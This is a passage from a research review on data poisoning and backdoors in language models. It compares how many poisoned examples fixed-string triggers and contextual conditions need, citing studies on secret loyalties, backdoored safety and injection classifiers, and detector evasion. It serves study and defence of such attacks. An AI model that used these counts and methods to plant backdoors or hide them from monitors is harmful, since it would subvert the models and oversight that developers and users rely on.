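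Large amounts of ordinary data might achieve the same selectivity. The three models with diluted training data had selectivities of at least 98.5% on both kinds of near miss. Lamerton and Roger describe those datasets as poisoned examples in ordinary WildChat conversations and don't mention near-miss negatives. The result is little evidence for the effect of ordinary data if the datasets included those negatives, but if they didn't, hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations replaced about 21,000 well-chosen ones.

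### Conditions that nobody chose

The harmless examples in a training set help determine which condition a model learns, even when the trainer did not intend it to learn one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied ways to prevent emergent misalignment, including diluting the harmful training data with harmless data. They found that dilution often leaves the misbehaviour in place but ties it to some feature of the harmful examples.

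In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes. Fish recipes made up 20% of the set and each contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes were normal. The model was then asked general questions in two versions, one plain and one with a maritime theme. For the three highlighted pairs of questions, it gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner for historical figures.

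The recipes all had the same format, so fish was the main feature that separated the harmful ones from the rest. The normal recipes acted as near-miss negatives, although Dubiński and colleagues had included them to make the model safer. The condition also extended beyond recipes to the sea in general. This took fairly little data, since the 20% mix can't have contained more than about 750 poisonous recipes unless the team reused some of its 3,000 normal ones.

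In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code containing security flaws. Under normal questioning, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With a system message containing an instruction to answer in a Python template, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. They also tried training on insecure code first and helpful conversations afterwards. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the coding message still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

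Fine-tuning may reduce the loss in two ways, by changing the model's behaviour in general and by changing it in contexts like the harmful examples. Training on harmless data counteracts the general change, but the model can keep the contextual change without making any errors on that data.

These results can't be compared directly with the loyalty's 70% activation rate. The misaligned answers were a side effect of the training, and no rate was reported in the fish experiment for how often the model poisoned a new fish recipe. The sea-themed rates are also low. But the results show that a model can learn a contextual condition from a modest dataset, without tens of thousands of carefully paired examples. Making the condition precise may take more examples.

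The boundary of such a condition can also vary between training runs. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A system message during training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped this would explain the odd answers and stop the persona from appearing without the message. In most runs this worked, but the persona still appeared almost every time they restored the message. It also appeared at substantial rates under a message telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters. When the message asked the model to be funny while roleplaying, the model never claimed to be Hitler in some runs and did so up to 90% of the time in others, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

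### How the choice of test changes the result

Whether the loyalty counts as installed depends heavily on where the test conversations come from. If the standard were 80% activation, the three main models would pass on conversations like the training data, where the loyalty activates 85% to 93% of the time, but fail on the Grok-4 and Petri tests.

It is unclear whether the 85% to 93% in the blog post and the 70% in the paper describe the same trained models. The model sizes and training method match, but neither document says the models are identical, and the paper mentions earlier versions in its account of computing costs. The 7B model's misfire rate on wrong-activation conversations also differs: it was 27% in the post but 1.5% in the paper.

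The change of test probably accounts for much of that improvement, unless the poisoned examples changed as well. Better negatives could explain it if Lamerton and Roger retrained the model, but the version trained without any negatives also improved, with its misfire rate falling from 74% to 22%.

For the three models trained with negatives, activation and misfires both fell when the test changed. The gap between them was 60 to 72 percentage points in the post and about 68 in the paper. If the models were the same, they distinguished the two kinds of conversation about equally well on both tests, but were less likely to show the behaviour in unfamiliar conversations. Reporting only activation would make the Grok-4 test look like a failure to generalise, while reporting only selectivity would make it look like an improvement.

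On the near misses in the blog post, the 7B loyalty model's misfire rate was still well above 1% at the end of training. By that stricter standard, the loyalty was never installed, and the number of examples it needs is unknown. The recalculated 4-fold or 5-fold gap therefore applies only to the conversations that Grok-4 wrote.

Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty as a stronger tendency to favour the principal than the original model had. By that definition, the Petri test gives no evidence of a loyalty in the smallest model, because its rate of favouring the principal fell after training.

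Even a test with near misses and an untrained control can miss a learned condition if it compares the wrong prompts. *quillory-c0_matched* (bookxd, 2026) describes a small hackathon project that trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour an invented software vendor under conditions such as the user working in a regulated industry. The usual test compares prompts that name a regulated industry with prompts that name no industry, and it detected a learned condition in one of four training set-ups. Adding prompts that named an unregulated industry revealed one in all four, because the models had mostly learned to withhold the preference when the user's industry was unregulated.

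The project also trained a control model with no loyalty, using three random seeds. According to bookxd, one run still showed a statistically significant condition, although its training data contained none.

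## How few examples a fixed trigger needs, and why

For simple payloads, the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to install a fixed trigger is usually between ten and a few hundred. Souly and colleagues ran the largest study of this minimum, planting backdoors during both the initial training and the fine-tuning of language models.

### Poisoned documents in initial training

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained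 ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The payload was to write gibberish after the trigger.

The payload was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The minimum therefore lies between 100 and 250, but no numbers in that range were tested.

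The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold with little effect on how well the backdoor worked. Each model also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

Larger models in this design were mostly trained on more clean text, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, while more clean text may dilute the poison. The smaller models were also trained with half and double the clean text, which separates the two effects, and the amount of clean text still made little difference. There is some evidence that larger models do learn from fewer examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, five poisoned examples gave a 7B model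 an activation rate of 58%, but a 1.5B model a rate of zero.

### Examples or gradient steps

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with a different payload, switching from English to German after the trigger. Each poisoned sample had the trigger at a random position, with the next 300 tokens replaced by a German translation. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and activation again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share.

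The share of poisoned samples in each batch did matter, since the model needed more of them to reach a given activation rate when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. With their batch size of 1,024, 512 poisoned samples produce only one update if they share a batch, but spreading them over five batches produces five updates, each building on the last.

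The number of training steps can't be the whole explanation, because batches with more poisoned samples also needed slightly fewer steps. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, the backdoor was strong after only four batches, though these contained 4,096 poisoned samples. The backdoor was strong at that point whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) offers some support for counting training steps. In its experiments, one pass over a large dataset and ten passes over a small one gave similar results when the number of steps was the same. However, those experiments tested a different behaviour, which hardly appeared when the researchers trained on poisoned examples alone.

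The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may be one reason for the effect of density. Language models usually train with a version of Adam, which rescales each weight's change by the recent size of its gradients, so a batch with five times as many poisoned samples doesn't move the weights five times as far. The Pythia runs did not test this hypothesis.

### Counts in fine-tuning

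Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a three-word trigger. Each poisoned example was paired with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was answered with a refusal. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions. They trained for one epoch in batches of 32, on datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

They then searched for a formula that fits the results. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the activation rate was roughly

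$$A(k,n)=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in all | 100,000 examples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

Reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in the small dataset and 34 in the large one, which has a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, and the ceiling of 86% is too low for at least one of their models.

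That model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. It misfired 7% of the time on similar-looking triggers. This is only one model, but the result suggests that a fixed trigger can become selective quickly when the training data includes matched refusals. Lamerton and Roger's baseline took up to 16,000 samples to bring its misfires down to 1%.

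Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Activation of the language-switching payload passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The batch size was one and no example repeated, so the number of poisoned examples equals the number of gradient steps on poisoned data. The harmful-compliance payload took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 than in Llama, but the reason can't be determined because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training method.

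The number of poisoned examples needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. GPT-3.5 needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. Llama showed the same trend. A fourfold or fivefold difference between two studies could therefore come from the learning rate alone.

Clean data had some effect in these experiments. When the poisoned examples came first, long clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the backdoor's activation almost to zero. When they came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and more were needed after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The number of poisoned examples needed stays closest to constant when they are mixed evenly with clean ones.

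### Later counts

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) later found similar numbers with a one-word trigger and the single word "Sure" as the trained response. In Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, the share of triggered prompts that got this response rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The size of the dataset, from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, made little difference. GPT-3.5 reached its threshold at about 50 poisoned examples. At that count it also said "Sure" to some prompts without the trigger, but it almost stopped doing so above 100. When the researchers trained only on harmless prompts and tested on harmful ones, the threshold rose to about 150. The same trigger and response can evidently need three times as many examples when the test prompts are of a different kind from the training prompts.

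Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figure, in *Backdoor4Good*. They trained models to do something useful when a tag appears in the system prompt, such as giving a fixed identity string or refusing unsafe requests. They report near-perfect activation with 10 to 20 tagged examples in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while Gemma-2-9B needed more. The figure of 20 is imprecise, because the sizes they list are 10, 50, 100 and 200. They also trained for four epochs, so ten examples meant 40 exposures. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 25 examples gave full activation, but the model saw them repeatedly, for a total of about 140 exposures. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, the model saw each poisoned example once.

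In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative count of the examples needed. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA as a safety classifier that flags requests related to biological harm. Their trigger was a bracketed note that announced a debug mode and gave a 20-character password, which they put in front of harmful requests labelled as harmless. They tried 8, 16 and 32 poisoned examples, and 32 reliably installed the backdoor whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

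This made the classifier worse at catching other tricks that resembled the note. To prevent that, Bowers and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a near-miss negative, a harmful request with an altered version of the note and the correct label. A quarter of the altered notes had no password, and the rest had one that differed from the original by ten character edits. With the same exact trigger and payload, the backdoor now needed 256 poisoned examples, eight times as many as before, plus 256 negatives. The researchers think the number rose because the boundary between real and altered notes is hard to learn.

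Two further results suggest that it matters how close the negatives are to the trigger. When Bowers and colleagues instead added the same sort of trick with unrelated wording to 1% of the training data, 32 poisoned examples were still enough. They also repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 with an internal Anthropic dataset, where most of the altered notes had no password, so the model could mostly tell them apart by checking for one. The backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test requests with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 with 128. Each figure comes from a single run.

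The minimum of 750 poisoned examples in *SilentCall* is higher than these counts, but its training set consists largely of near misses, as in the harder version of the classifier experiment. The trigger is the year 2026 in the system message, and the clean examples give an earlier year. Each poisoned conversation is a copy of a clean one with the year changed and one command added. The payload and model also differ from those in the other studies, so the near misses may not account for the whole difference.

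A rare trigger string does not guarantee that a few examples will be enough either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a rare-string trigger in a 4-billion-weight model worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when 0.01% or less of the training data was poisoned. If the lower of the two rates tested, 0.0005%, is a share of tokens, it amounts to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents contained. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern in whether a backdoor installed successfully. For example, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of responses worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion.

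### Why a rare string is learned quickly

A simplified calculation shows why a rare string should be easy to learn. At some layer, a weight matrix $W$ turns the model's internal representation of the input, $x$, into an output $Wx$. Suppose an example produces the error signal $\delta$ at that output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta x^{\top}$. For another input, with representation $x'$, the output then shifts by

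$$-\eta\,\delta\,(x\cdot x')$$

The dot product $x\cdot x'$ measures how much the two representations overlap. A training example therefore has a large effect on inputs with similar representations and almost none on inputs with unrelated ones.

Every poisoned example contains the same trigger string, so the examples' representations overlap at the trigger's positions. If the payload is also the same each time, the error signals point in similar directions and the updates add up. The rest of the prompt varies, so its contributions partly cancel. Over $k$ examples, the shared part of the change grows in proportion to $k$, while unrelated parts grow only as about $\sqrt{k}$. After 100 examples, the shared part has grown by a factor of 100 and the unrelated parts by a factor of about 10.

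Clean examples almost never contain the trigger string, and their representations overlap little with the trigger's, so they hardly weaken the link between trigger and payload, however many there are. This would explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The trigger doesn't have to be a rare word. Tan and colleagues got similar activation with "make" as with "xylophone", probably because "make" is rare at the very end of a prompt, where they put it. With few poisoned examples, though, misfires varied more from run to run for "make".

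The same calculation can account for the eightfold increase in the classifier experiment. Suppose an altered note overlaps 90% with the real one, and its correct label produces an equal and opposite error signal. The pair then strengthens the link by only $1-0.9=0.1$ times as much as the poisoned example would alone, so the model needs about ten times as many poisoned examples. The 90% is invented, but the example illustrates how near-miss negatives could oppose the backdoor when ordinary clean data doesn't.

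Trained models show signs of this kind of shortcut. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the trigger was a citation of one numbered internet standard, called an RFC. After 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs in the same form activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations of standards other than RFCs activated it 17% of the time. The model had attached the payload to the uncommon token "RFC", and the rest of the phrase had little effect. A Llama model trained on the same trigger relied on the word "per" instead, so the shortcut isn't always the rarest token.

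Khilar found a trace of the trigger in the weights. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original and ranks tokens by how unusually the early layers have changed for them. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, as we would expect if training repeatedly adjusted the weights for the same few tokens. But when Khilar reset all of the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so these changes accompany the backdoor but are not necessary for it.

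In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues trained one model to write triggers that another model could learn to detect. Without an extra incentive to be subtle, the first model often just inserted a constant string.

### Evidence from learning speed

Models usually learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task in the same training set. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which tested nine attacks on image classifiers, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, but in some runs with the BadNets attack the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly, even though the backdoor eventually worked well. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT, a language model, on labelling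 the sentiment of film reviews. The model learned the backdoor considerably faster than the sentiment task, whether the trigger was rare words or a fixed sentence. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of the backdoor rule, which maps many different inputs to one output.

There is also direct evidence about gradients. *BackdoorBench* found that gradients from poisoned examples were larger and more consistent from example to example than those from clean ones, especially early in training. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) reports that in text-generating models, gradients from poisoned examples form a tight cluster, separate enough from those of clean examples that a defender can remove the poisoned examples before training. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), researchers added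 a branch to image classifiers to absorb easy shortcuts. The branch amplified the consistent gradients from poisoned examples but not the varied gradients from clean ones.

Wu and colleagues point out that gradients from poisoned and clean data often conflict, which seems to contradict the idea that clean data doesn't oppose the backdoor. The conflict may arise because the two sets contain similar prompts with different target outputs. A poisoned review and an ordinary one share most of their features, and the two examples push the model's response to those features in opposite directions. The trigger is the one feature on which they don't conflict, so the conflict over the other features could help tie the backdoor to the trigger, though this explanation is untested.

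These studies compare a backdoor with an ordinary task, such as classifying images or judging sentiment. They support the explanation of why a fixed string is quick to learn, but they don't measure how much more slowly a model would learn an activation condition with the same payload.

### Why the curve is flat and then steep

Activation usually stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, as it did between 10 and 25 poisoned examples in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* and within a single training run in Lamerton and Roger's baseline. Part of this shape comes from how researchers measure activation, because the payload can become steadily more likely for some time before it appears in the model's output.

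Suppose the log-odds of the payload, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, start at −8 and rise by 0.4 with each poisoned example. The probability $p$ is then 2% after 10 examples, 50% after 20 and 98% after 30. Although the log-odds rise steadily, a test that counts payloads would show almost nothing for the first 10 examples and then a jump around the 20th. Many tests also take the model's most likely token at every position, which makes the jump sharper because a payload with a probability of 49% may never appear.

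*SilentCall* reports a result consistent with this explanation. Four runs with the same data counts but different random seeds finished with training losses within 0.007 of each other, yet their activation rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Near the threshold, a small difference in what the model has learned can determine whether the payload appears.

The learning itself may also be delayed. If $a$ is how strongly the model detects the trigger and $b$ is how strongly that detection produces the payload, the effect on the output is roughly their product, $ab$. The gradient for each is then proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small and rapidly once they are larger. This is a hypothesis about backdoors, based on how simple networks learn.

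Related experiments have found such delays. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes plateaus followed by abrupt improvement on an isolated task, and suggests that the same happens in ordinary training when a model must first build a new internal circuit. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked a small model after every gradient step. The measured signal barely moved for nine steps and then jumped on one test sentence, but drifted gradually on another. A higher learning rate could turn a gradual change into a jump.

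The RFC backdoor also responded more broadly to other RFC citations as it grew stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. The paper suggests that the model first learns something close to the exact phrase and then reorganises around the single token. If so, the way activation is measured does not fully explain the steep part of the curve. Tracking the payload's log-odds during the flat part would help to settle this, because a steady rise would suggest that the measurement causes the apparent jump, while a long plateau would suggest a real delay in learning.

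## Whether the condition, not the payload, is the hard part

Lamerton and Roger's loyalty model had to detect that a user held extreme views that would help one politician, whereas their baseline model only had to detect one sentence. Learning to recognise the context could therefore be what took so many examples, regardless of the payload. An experiment could test this by keeping the payload the same and changing only the condition. If the explanation is right, a contextual condition should need thousands of examples even when the payload is a single word.

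The eightfold increase that Bowers and colleagues found after adding near-miss negatives only partly tests whether the condition is the hard part. Their trigger was still an exact string, so the result shows how many more examples a model needs to learn a precise boundary, which may differ from how many more it needs to learn to recognise a context.

### Two fixed strings with one payload

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares two fixed trigger strings. The model sorts prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system, and the payload is to label an injection as harmless. The main trigger, the RFC citation, contains an uncommon token. The second, a claim of administrator approval, is about twice as long and consists mostly of common English words.

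With 25 poisoned examples, the RFC trigger worked on 100% of test prompts. The second trigger worked on 82%, 90% and 67% in three runs with different random seeds, an average of 79%. The study did not test more than 25 examples, so a few more might have been enough to reach 100%. The RFC trigger averaged 79% with 21 examples, which suggests that the second trigger needs a few more examples to work equally often, though the rates around that point are noisy.

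The model also learned the second trigger differently. In one run, the exact phrase triggered the payload 82% of the time, and changing its verb or the code at its end reduced this to 78%. Writing it in capitals reduced it to 42%, and unrelated prefixes had almost no effect. The payload seems to depend on several of the phrase's words together, perhaps because none of them is rare enough to act as a trigger alone.

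The two triggers differ in length and meaning as well as rarity. The second is a claim of special authority, the kind of text that an injection classifier learns to flag, so it may push the model towards the label that the payload has to avoid.

### Text length as the condition

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length, such as 90 tokens, regardless of its wording. In the basic experiments, the payload was one fixed answer to a classification question, such as labelling every long news article "World".

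With 90 poisoned examples, the activation rate averaged 91%, and it came close to 100% once poisoned examples made up about 5% of the training data. Training raised the rate from a baseline of about 25%, the share of test inputs to which a model without the backdoor gave the target label. Even so, this contextual condition with a trivial payload needed about the same number of examples as many fixed triggers.

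Wen and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to respond to length. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold, and changed only the position numbers that encode how far apart the tokens are. The model gave the target label to 24% of the texts at normal spacing, 82% when the spacing was doubled and 100% when it was tripled.

The condition was probably easy to learn because language models already represent length. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using a model's internal activations, and it worked from the early layers of both a clean model and a backdoored one. The signal weakened towards the last layers of the clean model but remained perfect throughout the backdoored one. Fine-tuning therefore had to preserve an existing signal and connect it to a label, which is presumably easier than building a new signal.

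Wen and colleagues trained a model to produce the payload only if the input began with a code word and was also long enough. The training set had 3,000 clean examples and 300 examples each of inputs that met only the code-word condition, only the length condition, or both. The model began to produce the payload on short inputs with the code word. It had learned the string more strongly than the length, although the data gave both equal importance. This is good evidence that a fixed string is the easier condition to learn. But the researchers could correct the imbalance by sampling more examples near the length boundary, so a dataset of this size was still enough to teach the harder condition.

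Length was also harder to learn precisely. In another experiment, the payload was to repeat the system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The model did this 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Adding more near-miss examples around a boundary reduced misfires there but also lowered the highest activation rate. A code word has no such gradual boundary because it is either present or absent.

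Unlike a rare code word, a contextual condition can also appear by chance in clean examples. Wen and colleagues tested how much this weakens a backdoor by adding correctly labelled clean examples that met the length condition. When the backdoor required one exact length, activation was 97% with 20 of these examples and 78% with 100. When it required a minimum length, activation fell only from 98% to 95%. An attacker who chooses a common context might therefore need extra poisoned examples to outweigh the clean ones. This is unlikely to account for many of the extra examples the loyalty needed, because few ordinary chatbot conversations involve extremist supporters of one politician.

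However, length is an unusual kind of context because transformers need position information to process any text, whereas recognising extreme political intent requires interpreting what the user means.

### A topic against trigger words

Das and colleagues compared trigger words with a condition that depends on meaning. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to be negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. With a semantic trigger, any prompt about the topic was meant to produce the negative response, while a syntactic trigger also required the prompt to contain chosen words.

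They did not measure how many examples each backdoor needed. They varied the share of poisoned data and had another language model score how negative the responses were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The table averages their scores over the three topics, for four of the training methods:

- **Composite trigger.** Several trigger words must appear together in different parts of the prompt.
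- **EmbedX.** The method adjusts the model's internal representations of the trigger words.
- **Topic, plain.** Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on prompts about the topic, with target responses from Llama itself.
- **Topic, VPI.** Virtual Prompt Injection, a 2023 method with target responses from GPT-4.

| Poisoned share | Composite trigger | EmbedX | Topic, plain | Topic, VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
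| 5% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The plain fine-tuning results seem to support the idea that the condition is the hard part. The model's score stayed close to the original even when half of the data was negative about the topic. It rose to 0.42 only when all of the data was poisoned, which left no clean examples to distinguish from the poisoned ones. The larger Llama-2-13b-chat showed the same pattern, scoring 0.13 with half of the data poisoned and 0.44 with all of it poisoned. Both models could learn to be negative, but had difficulty learning to do so for one topic while also training on ordinary data.

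Virtual Prompt Injection undermines that interpretation. It trains a model to behave as if someone had added a hidden instruction to every prompt on a topic. For example, the attacker collects prompts about a politician, adds an instruction to describe that politician negatively, and has a capable model answer them. The attacker then trains the target model on the original prompts paired with the negative answers.

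This method scored 0.40 with only 5% of the data poisoned. The condition was the same as in plain fine-tuning, so recognising the topic can't have been the obstacle. Das and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's responses were better training data. They also used the original software and settings for Virtual Prompt Injection, so the settings could be responsible instead. Either way, changing the responses and the training procedure mattered far more than changing from trigger words to a topic.

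Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias. Most of that advantage comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, since plain fine-tuning on topics averaged 0.21 across all shares of poisoned data, the same as the composite trigger. The comparison is not very informative about positive bias, because the original model was already so positive that no method changed it much.

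The scores also cover only prompts where the trigger was present, so a model that had become negative about every politician would score as well as one that was negative only about Joe Biden. The results therefore show that a broad topic can trigger a behaviour after little training, but not how much more training it would take to keep the behaviour from spreading to similar topics.

In a July 2026 preprint on a code-writing model with 350 million weights, fixed strings had a larger advantage. With the same three payloads, comments inserted into the code activated the payload 91% of the time, while structural changes, such as renaming a variable, did so 31% of the time. Models trained on one structural change also wrongly activated the payload on 42% to 55% of inputs with other structural changes, as if they had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general.

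This preprint deserves less weight than the other studies. It tests one small model, and its training runs used a single random seed. Its trigger categories are also misleading for this question. It classes the comments as semantic triggers, although each is an exact string, and two of its five structural triggers also insert fixed text. At most, it suggests that when the payload is the same, a pattern that can take many forms is harder to learn than an exact string.

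### Contextual backdoors from a few hundred poisoned examples

The strongest evidence against the idea that the condition takes many training examples to learn comes from a study of backdoor detection. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained four conditional behaviours into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as test cases, using the same model as Lamerton and Roger.

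| Activation condition | Payload |
|---|---|
| The user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter | One of 30 Voldemort quotations |
| The user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position | An answer that favours redistribution |
| The user reveals acute emotional distress | An inappropriately romantic tone |
| The user expresses overt racism | Sexist content that is not racist |

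None of these conditions depends on a fixed phrase. For example, the model should respond with a quotation when a user expresses strong love for the Harry Potter series, but answer normally when asked about the plot of one of the books. The quotation depends on both the topic and the user's enthusiasm, much as the loyalty depends on both extreme intent and the right politician.

Each training set had about 3,000 to 10,000 examples, 90% of which were ordinary instructions and responses. The rest were split roughly evenly between poisoned examples and near-miss negatives, so the models saw only about 150 to 500 different examples of each. With 32 examples per batch, training took a few hundred gradient steps.

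The training behind these figures worked, but fewer examples might have been enough. Haselhorst and colleagues increased the training for each behaviour until it was reliable, and they report no runs that establish the minimum. They report that the Harry Potter model activated on 100% of the prompts that met the condition and on none of the others.

Lamerton and Roger's main file had about 39,000 poisoned conversations, 78 times as many as the larger of these sets and 260 times as many as the smaller. Neither team measured the minimum needed, so the ratios only compare how much data each team chose to use. But these four behaviours worked, so contextual conditions do not always take tens of thousands of examples to learn.

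The loyalty might still need more training examples for several reasons. Extreme intent can emerge gradually over a conversation, while Haselhorst and colleagues used single prompts. Their test prompts came from the same process as their training data, which makes the test easier, though the 7B loyalty model reached 93% on a test of that kind. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, so the two experiments differ in training method as well as in condition.

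As in Lamerton and Roger's baseline, the Harry Potter model took longer to learn selectivity than activation. In the first few dozen steps, it misfired on a significant fraction of prompts that did not meet the condition, but these misfires later disappeared. Early training seems to have taught the model a broad condition, which later training narrowed.

The detection results suggest that the broad condition included both the topic of Harry Potter and obsession with fictional series more generally. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to copy the backdoored model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed. The difference was about six standard deviations above the average for prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter, and about three for prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series.

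The two-part condition produced a similar result. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, but neither kind reliably activated the behaviour. This fits with fine-tuning having combined concepts the model already had. The method shows where the models differ, but it can't establish how training produced the difference.

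Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their detector by penalising the model during training for changing its internal activations on near misses. At the lowest penalty they tried, the backdoor's activation rate fell from 100% to 43% and misfires rose from zero to 6%. The model may need to change how it processes near misses to distinguish them from prompts that meet the condition. But the two kinds of prompt are very similar, so the penalty could also have made the payload harder to learn.

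### What a count of possible rules predicts

Learning theory offers another way to compare conditions, by counting how many rules the learner has to choose between. Suppose the learner picks one rule from a finite set $H$, and one rule in the set is always right. Consider a bad rule, one that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it correctly predicts all of $m$ random examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

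$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With this many examples, any rule that fits all of them will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The count $m$ includes both poisoned and clean examples.

Take $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, which means an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the condition is an unknown string of 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^8$ possible rules, and

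$$m \ge 100\,(8\ln 50{,}000+\ln 20)\approx 9{,}000$$

Now suppose the condition is a combination of 3 features of the context, such as "the user is angry" or "the topic is politics", from a list of 1,000. There are about 166 million combinations, and

$$m \ge 100\,\left(\ln\binom{1000}{3}+\ln 20\right)\approx 2{,}200$$

In experiments, the string is easier to learn than the context, although by this count it should be about four times harder. Models learn many fixed strings from tens or hundreds of poisoned examples, and when either a code word or text length could serve as the trigger, training favoured the code word.

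The formula gets the order wrong partly because it treats every rule alike. It gives a number of examples that is enough for any learner whose rule fits the data, even one that always chooses the worst such rule. A trained network strongly favours some rules over others. A more general version of the bound gives each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before training, with the weights adding up to at most 1:

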